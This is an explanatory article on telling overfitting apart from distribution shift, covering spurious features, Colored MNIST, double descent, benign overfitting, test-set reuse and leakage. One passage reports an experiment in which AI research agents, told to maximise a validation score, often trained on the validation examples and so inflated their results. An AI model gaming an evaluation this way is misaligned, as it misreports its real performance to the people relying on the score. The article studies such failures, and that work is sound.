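# Overfitting versus generalisation failure: how to tell when a model has learned patterns that will break in deployment

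## What is the difference between overfitting and failing on a changed population?

In machine learning, engineers fit a predictive rule to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. They collect inputs with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them, and a training procedure searches for a rule (the *model*) that reproduces those answers. People then use the model on inputs whose answers they do not have, where it often does worse than it did in testing.

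That drop can have two different causes. The model may have fitted accidents of its particular training examples, which is *overfitting*, or it may have learned a pattern that held where the examples came from but does not hold where people use the model. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) lists both too little data and the wrong kind of data among the things to ask about when an algorithm fails in practice. More data of the same kind helps against overfitting but does not fix a pattern that fails in the new setting, and the usual way of testing a model does not reveal such a pattern either.

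### Samples, populations and error

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn from colour and softness which papayas taste good. The papayas already tasted are the *training sample*, a finite list of pairs (x, y), where x holds the input features and y is the right answer, or *label*. The *population* is a probability distribution over such pairs, which fixes how often each combination of colour, softness and taste occurs on the island. Nobody observes the population directly, but the standard theory assumes that every example in the sample is an independent draw from it.

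A *loss function* turns each prediction into a penalty. For a yes-or-no question the usual penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is simply the error rate. Averaging over the whole population gives the *risk* of a rule f. Averaging over the n training examples gives its *empirical risk*, better known as training error:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{loss}(f(X),Y)], \qquad R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}(f(x_i),y_i).$$

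The goal is to minimise the risk, but only the training error is available, so ordinary training picks the candidate rule with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. This is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM).

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the *generalisation gap* as $R(f) - R_S(f)$, the error on the training population minus the error on the training sample. Overfitting widens this gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme case. Suppose papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2, with colour on one axis and softness on the other, and the tasty ones fill an inner square of area 1. A rule that returns the recorded taste of any papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for every other papaya makes no training errors, so ERM may well select it. Across the whole population, it is wrong half the time, because a new papaya will almost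 never match one in the sample, so the rule answers "not tasty" when half of all papayas are tasty.

The standard defence is to hold back a *test set*, a random part of the collected data that is never used in training. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that this works because the rule is already fixed by the time of testing and does not depend on the test examples, so measuring its error only requires estimating an average. Training error is generally too low because it is measured on the same examples that shaped the rule.

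Test error is also a good estimate of population error. If a model is chosen without using the n test rows, the probability that its population error exceeds its test error by ε or more is at most $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$ (Hoeffding's inequality). With 10,000 test rows, the population error is less than about 1.2 percentage points above the test error, with 95% probability. This guarantee weakens if people keep using the same test set to choose between models, and it applies only to the population that supplied the test rows.

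### When the population itself changes

Training data rarely comes from a single uniform source. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that it may come from different users, continents or years. They treat each source, with its own distribution, as an *environment*, and a rule has a separate risk in each one. An environment can be a hospital, a country or a camera.

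Write P for the population behind the training data and Q for the population on which people use the model. Then

$$R_Q(f) = R_S(f) + \underbrace{R_P(f) - R_S(f)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{effect of the shift}}.$$

This is trivially true, since the terms cancel, but it usefully separates the two failures. Overfitting appears in the generalisation gap. Any difference between P and Q is a *distribution shift*, and whatever harm it does appears in the last term. A random test set from P measures *in-distribution* accuracy but not that last term. Measuring *out-of-distribution* accuracy requires data from a different distribution.

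P and Q can differ in several ways. The joint probability of an input x and its label y factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating class proportions, derives each of the three standard kinds of shift by holding one of these factors fixed.

*Covariate shift* changes the mix of inputs but not the relation between input and correct answer. For example, markets may sell more hard green papayas in the rainy season, while a hard green papaya remains as likely to taste bad as before. A rule's error rate can still rise if the rule is less accurate on hard green papayas.

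*Label shift* changes how common each class is, but not what examples of each class look like. Flu has the same symptoms in January as in June, but more patients have it in January. Suppose 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. If a tenth of all patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 31%. If half of them do, the probability is 80%. So p(y|x), here the probability of flu given a cough, changes even though the symptoms of flu stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes this side effect in its table of which distributions change under each type of shift.

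*Concept shift* changes the relation between input and correct answer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which is "soda" in some parts of the United States and "pop" in others. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness change in the same way over time. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the correct answer is.

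These categories can be hard to apply to real cases. Definitions of concept shift differ on whether the mix of inputs must stay fixed, and a change of hospital or country usually shifts several of these distributions at once. Comparing the right answers "at the same input" also requires that the input occur in both populations, and often it doesn't. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) avoids ill-defined comparisons by pairing inputs across the two populations through optimal transport (roughly, rearranging one distribution into the other with the least total movement) and then comparing the distribution of answers within each pair.

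### Two meanings of "spurious"

Much of the confusion between the two failures comes from the word "spurious", which people use both for correlations that arose by chance and for real correlations that they didn't want the model to learn.

Some patterns appear in a sample only by luck. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne, until some colour passes the conventional 5% threshold for significance. With twenty colours and no real link, the chance of at least one hit is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The link will almost certainly be gone in a new group of people. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) proposes the name "coincidental correlation" for this, and notes that it tends to zero as the sample grows. Between two unrelated quantities, the correlation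 in a sample of n rows is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so about 0.2 with 25 rows and 0.01 with 10,000.

The other kind of spurious correlation does not fade with more data. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the link between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Statisticians would call this link spurious because neither causes the other; both follow the phase of the moon. But the link will still hold next year, and a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do fairly well. It would go wrong only if conditions changed, for instance if somebody moved the light sensor under a street lamp.

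Bell and Wang also discuss a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. The network had learned to find a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different spots, so its position was a good clue to how common pneumonia was where the X-ray was taken. Training on more X-rays from the same three hospitals, however many, would not have removed that clue.

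*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, divides spurious correlations into world-induced and sampling-induced ones. Its world-induced example is the background in bird photographs, since waterbirds really do appear over water more often than landbirds. Its sampling-induced example is a hypothetical dataset in which a photographer's signature appears on waterbird pictures and never on landbird pictures. "Sampling-induced" here refers to a biased way of collecting pictures, not to chance correlations in a finite sample. The survey explicitly assumes that drawing rows from the biased source adds no further error. If that dataset were shuffled and split in half, the signature would predict the waterbirds in both halves.

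Splitting the data at random is the practical way to tell coincidences from correlations that are real in the training population. A coincidence in one part of the data has no reason to recur in the other, whereas a real correlation recurs in any reasonably large random held-out portion and fails only when the population changes.

The literature does not distinguish the two. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, uses a single definition of spurious correlation for relationships that are "coincidental or confounded by an external variable". Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common idea, found in 126 of the papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise to unseen data. A model that relies on such a correlation is then said to have overfitted, whether or not the population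 changed.

*Chance correlation* is a clearer term for the jelly bean example, and *spurious feature* is better kept for an input feature that predicts the answer in the training population but doesn't predict it, or predicts it differently, in deployment. A *core feature*, by contrast, has a relation to the answer that holds in every environment of interest. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and scores well on ordinary test data.

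### Two bits and three rules

Kamath and colleagues use an example small enough to compute by hand. It is a simplified version of Colored-MNIST, a 2019 image task in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour correlated with the class label.

The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model sees two bits, each also +1 or −1. The *shape* bit stands for what the digit looks like, and it disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment. The *colour* bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% of the time in the other. The two training environments are the same size, so colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time in the pooled data. In deployment, it disagrees 90% of the time. Within each environment, the two bits' errors are independent.

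The shape rule answers with the shape bit, and the colour rule answers with the colour bit. A third rule, which is not in the paper, is a version of the papaya memoriser that uses a lookup table keyed on row number. It returns the stored label for each training row and +1 for any other row number.

| Rule | Error on training rows | Error on new rows, same environments | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
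| Lookup table | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour | 15% | 15% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In terms of the equation above, the lookup table's 50% error in deployment comes entirely from the generalisation gap. The colour rule has almost no generalisation gap, and its 90% error consists of 15 points that were visible from the start and 75 points from the shift. The shape rule's 25% error was present from the start.

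The usual check is to compare training error with test error. The lookup table fails it, because its error rises from 0% in training to 50% on the test set. The colour and shape rules both pass with no gap between the two errors, so the gap gives no reason to choose one over the other. The colour rule's test error is ten points lower, so an engineer following standard practice would deploy that rule, and it would then be wrong nine times out of ten.

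A bigger or more careful test would not have helped either. If the measured error is 15% on 10,000 test rows, then by the bound given earlier, the true error in the training population is very probably below 16.2%. This is correct, but it puts no limit on the error for the people in deployment.

Could a cleverer rule, one that used both bits, have avoided the trap? Here are the expected counts in 10,000 rows.

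| | Training population | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits right | 6,375 | 750 |
| Only shape right | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Only colour right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Both bits wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

When the two bits agree, the best rule in training is to follow them, because they are both right far more often than both wrong. They disagree in 3,250 training rows, and colour is right in 2,125 of those, about 65%. A rule that minimises training errors must therefore follow colour whenever the bits disagree, which makes it identical to the colour rule. Its 15% error is the lowest that any rule based on these two bits can reach in the training population, and ERM tends towards it because ERM minimises average training error. In deployment the bits disagree in 7,000 rows, and colour is right in 250 of them.

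Kamath and colleagues calculate the squared loss for predictors that output a number rather than just a sign. Given a shape bit of +1 and a colour bit of −1, the ERM predictor outputs about −0.31, which has the same sign as the colour bit but is much closer to 0. Its loss in deployment is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 for a predictor that ignores the input and always outputs 0. A predictor that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.375.

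If the model's input is both the shape and colour bits, this is concept shift, because the relation between input and correct answer changes. The mix of inputs also changes, since the bits agree less often in deployment. If the input is the shape bit alone, nothing changes, and shape is right 75% of the time both before and after. Whether a population has shifted, and in which way, therefore depends partly on which features the model uses. For the same reason, calling shape a core feature and colour a spurious one is a claim about a set of environments, which a single pooled dataset cannot establish.

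The colour rule can arguably be described as overfitting to environments instead of rows, since there are only two training environments and a pattern that holds in both could be a coincidence. I think there is something to this, but it requires a population of environments from which the training and deployment environments all come, and usually nobody has specified one. Without that population, there is no generalisation gap over environments to estimate. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who ask for correlations that generalise rarely say to which distributions. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, similarly find the phrase "out-of-distribution" so ambiguous that people may mistake progress on limited cases for progress in general. The two problems also still differ in practice, because more rows from the same two environments would shrink every chance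 correlation towards zero but leave colour's ten-point advantage unchanged.

The training data contains one hint that the colour rule is unstable, but pooling the rows from the two training environments hides it. Scored separately, the colour rule errs 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, while the shape rule errs 25% of the time in both. Because colour has the lower error in each environment, someone who looked only for the best score would still choose it.

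## How is overfitting recognised, and when does fitting noise do harm?

The lookup table in the two-bit example is easy to recognise as overfitting, but most real models learn some accidental patterns along with real structure. The classical way to judge how much of each a model has learned is to track its training and test error as the sample grows.

### Learning curves

Imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples from one population. *Bias* is the error of the average of all those models, and *variance* measures how widely the individual models scatter around that average. For squared error, the expected error on a new input is

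$$\text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where the noise is the part of the answer that no rule can predict from the input. Models with strong built-in assumptions, such as linearity, have high bias and low variance, as *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) explains, since a different sample would hardly change them. Flexible models have low bias and high variance. On the classical account, making a model more flexible keeps lowering its training error, while its test error falls at first and then rises.

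For linear regression, the expected training and test errors can be calculated exactly. Suppose there are 100 input features, all independent standard normal variables, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance 1. If the squares of the true weights sum to 4, a model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 5, and a model with the true weights has an error of 1. With n training rows, ordinary least squares has an expected training error of 1 − 100/n and an expected test error of 1 + 100/(n − 101), provided n is above 101.

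| Training rows | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.09 | 12.11 | 12.02 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

A *learning curve* plots these two errors against the number of rows. Training error rises with more rows because 100 weights can fit a smaller share of the noise in a larger sample. Test error falls for the same reason, and both approach the noise level of 1.

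*Regularisation*, any restraint on how closely a model fits its sample, also narrows the gap. With 110 rows, a well-chosen penalty on large weights would cut the test error from 12.11 to about 2.4. A gap that shrinks with regularisation or with more rows from the same source is the classic sign of overfitting. If both errors are high and close together, the model is probably too rigid, and more rows will hardly help. The colour rule has almost no gap at any sample size, so its learning curve doesn't show what happens in deployment.

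### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks often have many more adjustable parameters than training examples and still do well on new data, although on the classical account a model able to fit anything should generalise badly. One possible explanation was that the networks' design, or the regularisation applied in training, makes them effectively simpler than their parameter counts suggest.

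Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of training images with random ones. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and an Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters. With the true labels and no regularisation, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 90, although the network and the training procedure were the same.

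On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a network trained on random labels for more than a million images in 1,000 categories reached 95.2% training accuracy. A regularised network still reached about 90%. Regularisation was also not necessary for good results on the true labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, and 89.05% with both.

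*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if these networks were effectively simple, they should have had high training error on random labels. Instead, they fit the random labels almost perfectly. Rademacher complexity, a common theoretical measure of flexibility, is based on how well a class of models can fit random labels. For these networks it is therefore near its maximum, and the resulting guarantee on test error is so loose that it holds for any model. The experiment does not contradict the classical definitions of bias and variance, but it shows that the capacity to memorise a sample does not by itself predict a large gap between training and test error.

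### Double descent

The regression example behaves strangely with fewer than 100 rows. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training answers exactly, noise included, which is called *interpolation*. Suppose the training procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. For n below 99, the expected test error is

$$1 + 4\left(1-\frac{n}{100}\right) + \frac{n}{99-n}.$$

The second term measures the part of the true pattern the model missed, and the third measures the harm from fitting noise. Test error is 4.71 with 10 rows, 4.02 with 50 and 11.40 with 90, while training error is zero in all three cases.

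So going from 50 rows to 90 makes the model much worse, and it recovers only well after 100. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak in error where a model is barely able to fit its training set. With about 100 rows, essentially one set of weights fits every noisy answer, and those weights are usually very large. Many sets fit when there are only 50 rows, and the smallest of them avoids the most extreme weights.

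The same peak appears when the sample stays fixed and the model grows. Test error falls, rises to a peak near the point of interpolation, and then falls again, a pattern researchers call *double descent*. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels made wrong. The pattern also occurs outside deep learning, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades.

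The practical importance of double descent is easy to overstate. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that it is most prominent with added label noise and weaker when training stops early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. An engineer who sees test error rise with model size may be seeing the first half of a double descent, but a little regularisation can often address the problem with less compute than a far larger model would need.

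### When is a perfect fit to noisy labels harmless?

For n rows and d features, the regression formula gives the error added by fitting noise as n/(d − n − 1). With 50 rows and 100,000 features, this is only 0.0005, because the noise is spread so thinly over the weights that it barely affects new predictions. But the true pattern is spread just as thinly, so the model learns almost nothing.

A model can escape this if the true pattern lies along a few strong directions in the data and the noise can go into a great many weak ones. A *direction* here is a weighted combination of features, and it is strong if the inputs vary a lot along it. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this into an exact condition. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the successive directions. For each k, leave out the k strongest directions, and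 write $s_k$ for the sum of the remaining variances and $q_k$ for the sum of their squares. Two measures of how many weak directions remain are then

$$r_k=\frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k=\frac{s_k^2}{q_k}.$$

If all the remaining directions are equally weak, both simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

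$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the test error. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* weights from n rows, and the second is the cost of hiding the noise in the rest. With 1,000 rows, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, each term is 0.01. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with n times the largest λ, or the model loses the true pattern as it did above. When all these quantities tend to zero as the sample grows, the model fits every noisy label and still predicts about as well as possible. This is *benign overfitting*, a slightly awkward name, since the accidents are fitted but the higher error is missing.

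It is less clear how far this carries over to neural networks. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory beyond linear regression as far less developed, even for linear classification. Experiments suggest that overfitting in ordinary networks is usually not benign. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sorted learning methods by how their test error behaves as the sample grows without limit. A benign method approaches the lowest possible error, a catastrophic one ends up no better than guessing (or, when predicting a number, with unbounded error), and a tempered one ends up in between.

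The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, illustrates tempered overfitting. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, the rule copies a wrong label about a tenth of the time, however many examples it has. Mallinar and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks trained until they fitted every label. For each percentage point of wrong training labels, error on correctly labelled test images rose by roughly one percentage point, and larger training sets did not eliminate this increase. Networks whose training was stopped early came close to benign behaviour.

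In another of their experiments, a network had to learn to output the constant 1 from training answers with added noise. Its test error dropped quickly to almost the best possible value. Once its training error fell below the variance of the noise, which was also 1, the network could improve its fit only by fitting noise, and its test error rose for the rest of training. All these experiments used small or moderate datasets, so the result may not hold at much larger scale.

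Zero training error is therefore not enough to diagnose harmful overfitting. With noisy labels, it means the model has fitted noise, but the harm depends on what the model predicts for new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through information theory, finding that benign and tempered interpolators store the same amount of noise and differ only in how much of it they express in new predictions.

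The gap between training and test error can also mislead. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random in both the training and test sets. A model that fitted every training label and was right about every new example would still show a gap of 10 points, entirely because of the wrong test labels. A better check is to compare the model's test error with the error of the same model stopped early or regularised. If the restrained version does clearly better on new data from the same population, fitting the noise was harmful. Otherwise, fitting it is harmless, at least until the population changes.

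### Overfitting to the test set

All these comparisons rely on a test set that had no part in choosing the model. In practice people try many models and keep the one with the best score. Suppose someone tests 250 models on the same 500 held-out rows, and each model has a true accuracy of 85%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 4.5 points too high. With 10,000 rows, it would be about 1 point too high.

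The problem can get worse if earlier scores guide what is tried next, since the search can then favour models that suit the particular rows used for scoring. Two large studies seem to disagree about how much this matters in practice.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. A model overfitted to the public part should therefore score higher there than on the private part. The paper found little sign of this, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than about 1 point of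 accuracy. The few large differences came mostly from competitions with very small test sets or a split that was not random.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied software that automatically searches for the best algorithm and settings. The software scores each candidate on a *validation set*, held-out data reserved for making such choices. They ran 250 trials per search and repeated each search 100 times. Using Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to choose the next trial, they found adaptive overfitting on 41 of 48 classification datasets. On 29 two-class datasets, the chosen model's validation accuracy was 3.3 points too high on average.

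The conflict is partly about terminology. Roelofs and colleagues use *adaptive overfitting* for anything caused by reusing a test set. Schröder and colleagues reserve it for the drift caused by learning from past scores, and they count separately the part of the winning score that is due to luck. They detect the drift by checking whether the average gap is larger in later trials than in earlier ones. With 100 repetitions, even a small trend becomes statistically significant, so "41 of 48" is how often they found drift, not how large it was. On the one dataset they describe in detail, the last trials scored about 0.8 points too high on average. With a sensitive statistical test, the Kaggle study also found more discrepancies than chance alone would produce.

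The studies also measured different models. The 3.3-point figure is for the winner of each search, where luck has the most effect, while the Kaggle figures cover all submissions or the top 10%.

The size of the held-out set probably explains most of the rest. Schröder and colleagues used 500 validation rows for their larger datasets and fewer for many smaller ones. Three of the four most popular Kaggle accuracy competitions had public test sets of more than 50,000 rows, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) also found an effect of size across 2,047 datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Picking the highest-scoring of ten random seeds inflated scores noticeably at typical sizes, but the effect disappeared by 5,000 rows.

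Size cannot be the whole story, though. One of the popular Kaggle competitions had only 3,171 public test rows and over 24,000 submissions, and its best entries tended to do slightly better on the private part. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation: successful strategies are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. If a short message, chosen from M possible messages fixed in advance, is the only way that information from n validation rows can reach a model, then with probability 1 − δ its validation error lies within

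$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error (for losses between 0 and 1). The number of possible messages enters only through its logarithm, so a great deal of searching need not do much damage.

The researchers tested the idea with AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent searched for good models using validation scores, and a fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), without seeing the validation data. The fresh agent's result came within 5% of the original or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the original searches showed no overfitting. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agents had trained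 on the validation examples.

Other agent experiments look less reassuring. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier work that used a set of Kaggle-style tasks and found that choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That difference probably overstates the harm from choosing by validation score, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that did well on the test set by luck.

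### Leakage

Training on the validation examples is an extreme case of *leakage*, in which information that should be unavailable reaches the model during training or selection. Leakage is often accidental. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) gives an example. Many studies that try to detect schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, report accuracies of 95% or more. Recordings are scarce, so researchers usually cut each one into segments of a few seconds and treat every segment as a separate example.

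One public dataset has 28 people, half of them patients with schizophrenia, with up to 12 minutes of recording each, or 72 ten-second segments. If researchers shuffle the segments, train on nine tenths of them and test on the rest, a test segment will typically have about 65 others from the same person in the training data. A model can then recognise the person and recall the diagnosis without learning anything about schizophrenia.

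Racz and Csukly trained the same kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, with both ways of splitting. Accuracy was 97.5% when they split by segment but 64.7% when they kept all of a person's segments on the same side of the split. Guessing would give 50%. On two other datasets, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 82.3% and from 94.4% to 64.9%. A recent model pretrained on a large body of EEG data also lost 13 to 29 points, so a more advanced model did not solve the problem. The first dataset had only 28 people, which makes its corrected accuracy rough, but a drop of 33 points is too large for the small sample to explain.

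This is ordinary overfitting, but to 28 people rather than 2,000 segments. The usual check misses it because the test segments are not really new. A lookup table that recognises examples by their content shows the same effect. On a balanced two-class problem, it gets 50% of new rows wrong, but if 40% of the test rows also appear in the training data, its test error drops to 30%. More leakage further narrows the gap between training and test error.

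In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), the score of a model that detects security flaws in code rose almost linearly as the researchers added more of the test set to the training data. In language models, this leakage of test data into training is called benchmark contamination. Training and test curves that move closely together can also be a symptom of leakage, according to *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), although they are normally a good sign.

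Some kinds of leakage matter much more than others. Roth found that slips such as rescaling the features with averages computed from the whole dataset, test rows included, changed results by a negligible amount, though textbooks often warn against this rescaling. Choosing among models by their test scores raised the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by 0.040 on average, though part of that reflects real differences between the models. Copies of test rows in the training data did the most damage to flexible models such as decision trees. These figures are for tables of independent rows, so they do not cover cases like the EEG recordings.

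Leakage is common in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In the most recent broad search, a Princeton undergraduate thesis titled *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, Jerdee (2025) used language models to filter 5 million papers down to 1,000 and doubled the number of papers known to be affected.

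These totals are not rates, because they depend on where people have looked. The Princeton list also includes test sets drawn from the wrong population, which is distribution shift rather than leakage in the narrow sense. Within single fields, the rates vary widely. Of the 119 evaluations that Racz and Csukly screened, 74 had at least one form of leakage, 25 had none and 20 were too poorly described to judge. By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies as low risk.

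That rating relies on what the studies reported about their own methods, which may not be enough to reveal errors. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the code behind prominent papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in all four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage essentially disappeared, and readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone.

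## Why do models learn spurious patterns even with unlimited data?

A larger sample and an untouched test set protect against overfitting and leakage, but neither stops a model from learning the colour rule in the two-bit example. The problem extends well beyond that example because, if a feature adds information about the label in the training population, the best predictor for that population uses it, even if the pattern will not last.

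### The best predictor uses whatever helps

Write C for the core feature, S for some other feature and Y for the label. Suppose the model outputs probabilities, and its loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the lowest achievable loss is the *entropy* H, which measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the features. Adding S to C lowers it by

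$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,S)=I(Y;S\mid C),$$

the *conditional mutual information*. This is never negative, and it is zero only if S carries no information about the label beyond what C already provides. In every other case a model that ignores S has a higher loss than necessary, and more data from the same population will not change that. In the two-bit example, shape alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, while shape and colour together leave 0.51.

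A feature lowers the error rate only if it is informative enough to change the best guess for some inputs. If colour had disagreed with the label 30% of the time instead of 15%, the best guess would have depended on shape alone, and colour would have affected only the model's confidence.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, turn this reasoning into a definition. With P and Q again for the training and deployment populations, C is a core feature and S a spurious one if

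$$S \not\perp Y \mid C \ \text{ under } P, \qquad S \perp Y \mid C \ \text{ under } Q,$$

where ⊥ stands for independence. In training, S carries information about the label that C lacks, and in deployment it carries none.

In their own example, they train models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order does not affect which algorithm wins. However, it does change many of the features the model receives. A model with all the features had an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.85 on ordinary test functions and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both.

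The best predictor relies more heavily on the spurious feature S when the core feature C is noisier. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives an example in which the label is +1 or −1 and each feature equals the label plus normal noise. The best classifier weights each feature by one over the variance of its noise. (The paper's formula uses the standard deviation instead, which seems to be a slip.) If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in C and 2 in S, using both features raises accuracy from 84.1% to 86.8%. If S's correlation with the label then reverses in deployment, accuracy falls to 74.9%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression with many features, where relying on a spurious feature can improve in-distribution performance.

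### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave the standard demonstration with real images in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They started from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and gave each image a provisional label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of these labels to get the final ones. Next, they coloured each digit red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, and swapped the colour with the same probabilities as in the two-bit example (20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment). As a result, most images with label 1 are red in training but green in the test environment.

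The accuracies below, apart from the two theoretical rows, are averages over ten training runs of a small neural network.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) on coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The network that could not see colour was 14 points worse in the training environments and 56 points better in the test environment.

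Both kinds of failure contribute to the top row. As in the two-bit example, no rule can be right more than 85% of the time on fresh images from the training environments. The network's 87.4% is above that ceiling, so it must also have fitted some chance patterns in its sample. More images would remove the excess accuracy but not the reliance on colour. A rule that always followed colour would score 10% in the test environment, so the network's 17.1% suggests that it followed the digit in roughly one in nine of the images where digit and colour pointed to different labels.

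### Where spurious features come from

The researchers planted the spurious feature in Colored MNIST, but in ordinary datasets such features often come from how people selected the data. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a set of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so a network trained on it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The share of cows on pasture might be 80% in pictures from one country and 90% in those from another, but pooling and shuffling the data hides such differences, as it did with the colour rule. The makers of MNIST, for example, deliberately gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. Attackers can also plant a spurious feature by tampering with the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts this as a deliberate form of the same distortion.

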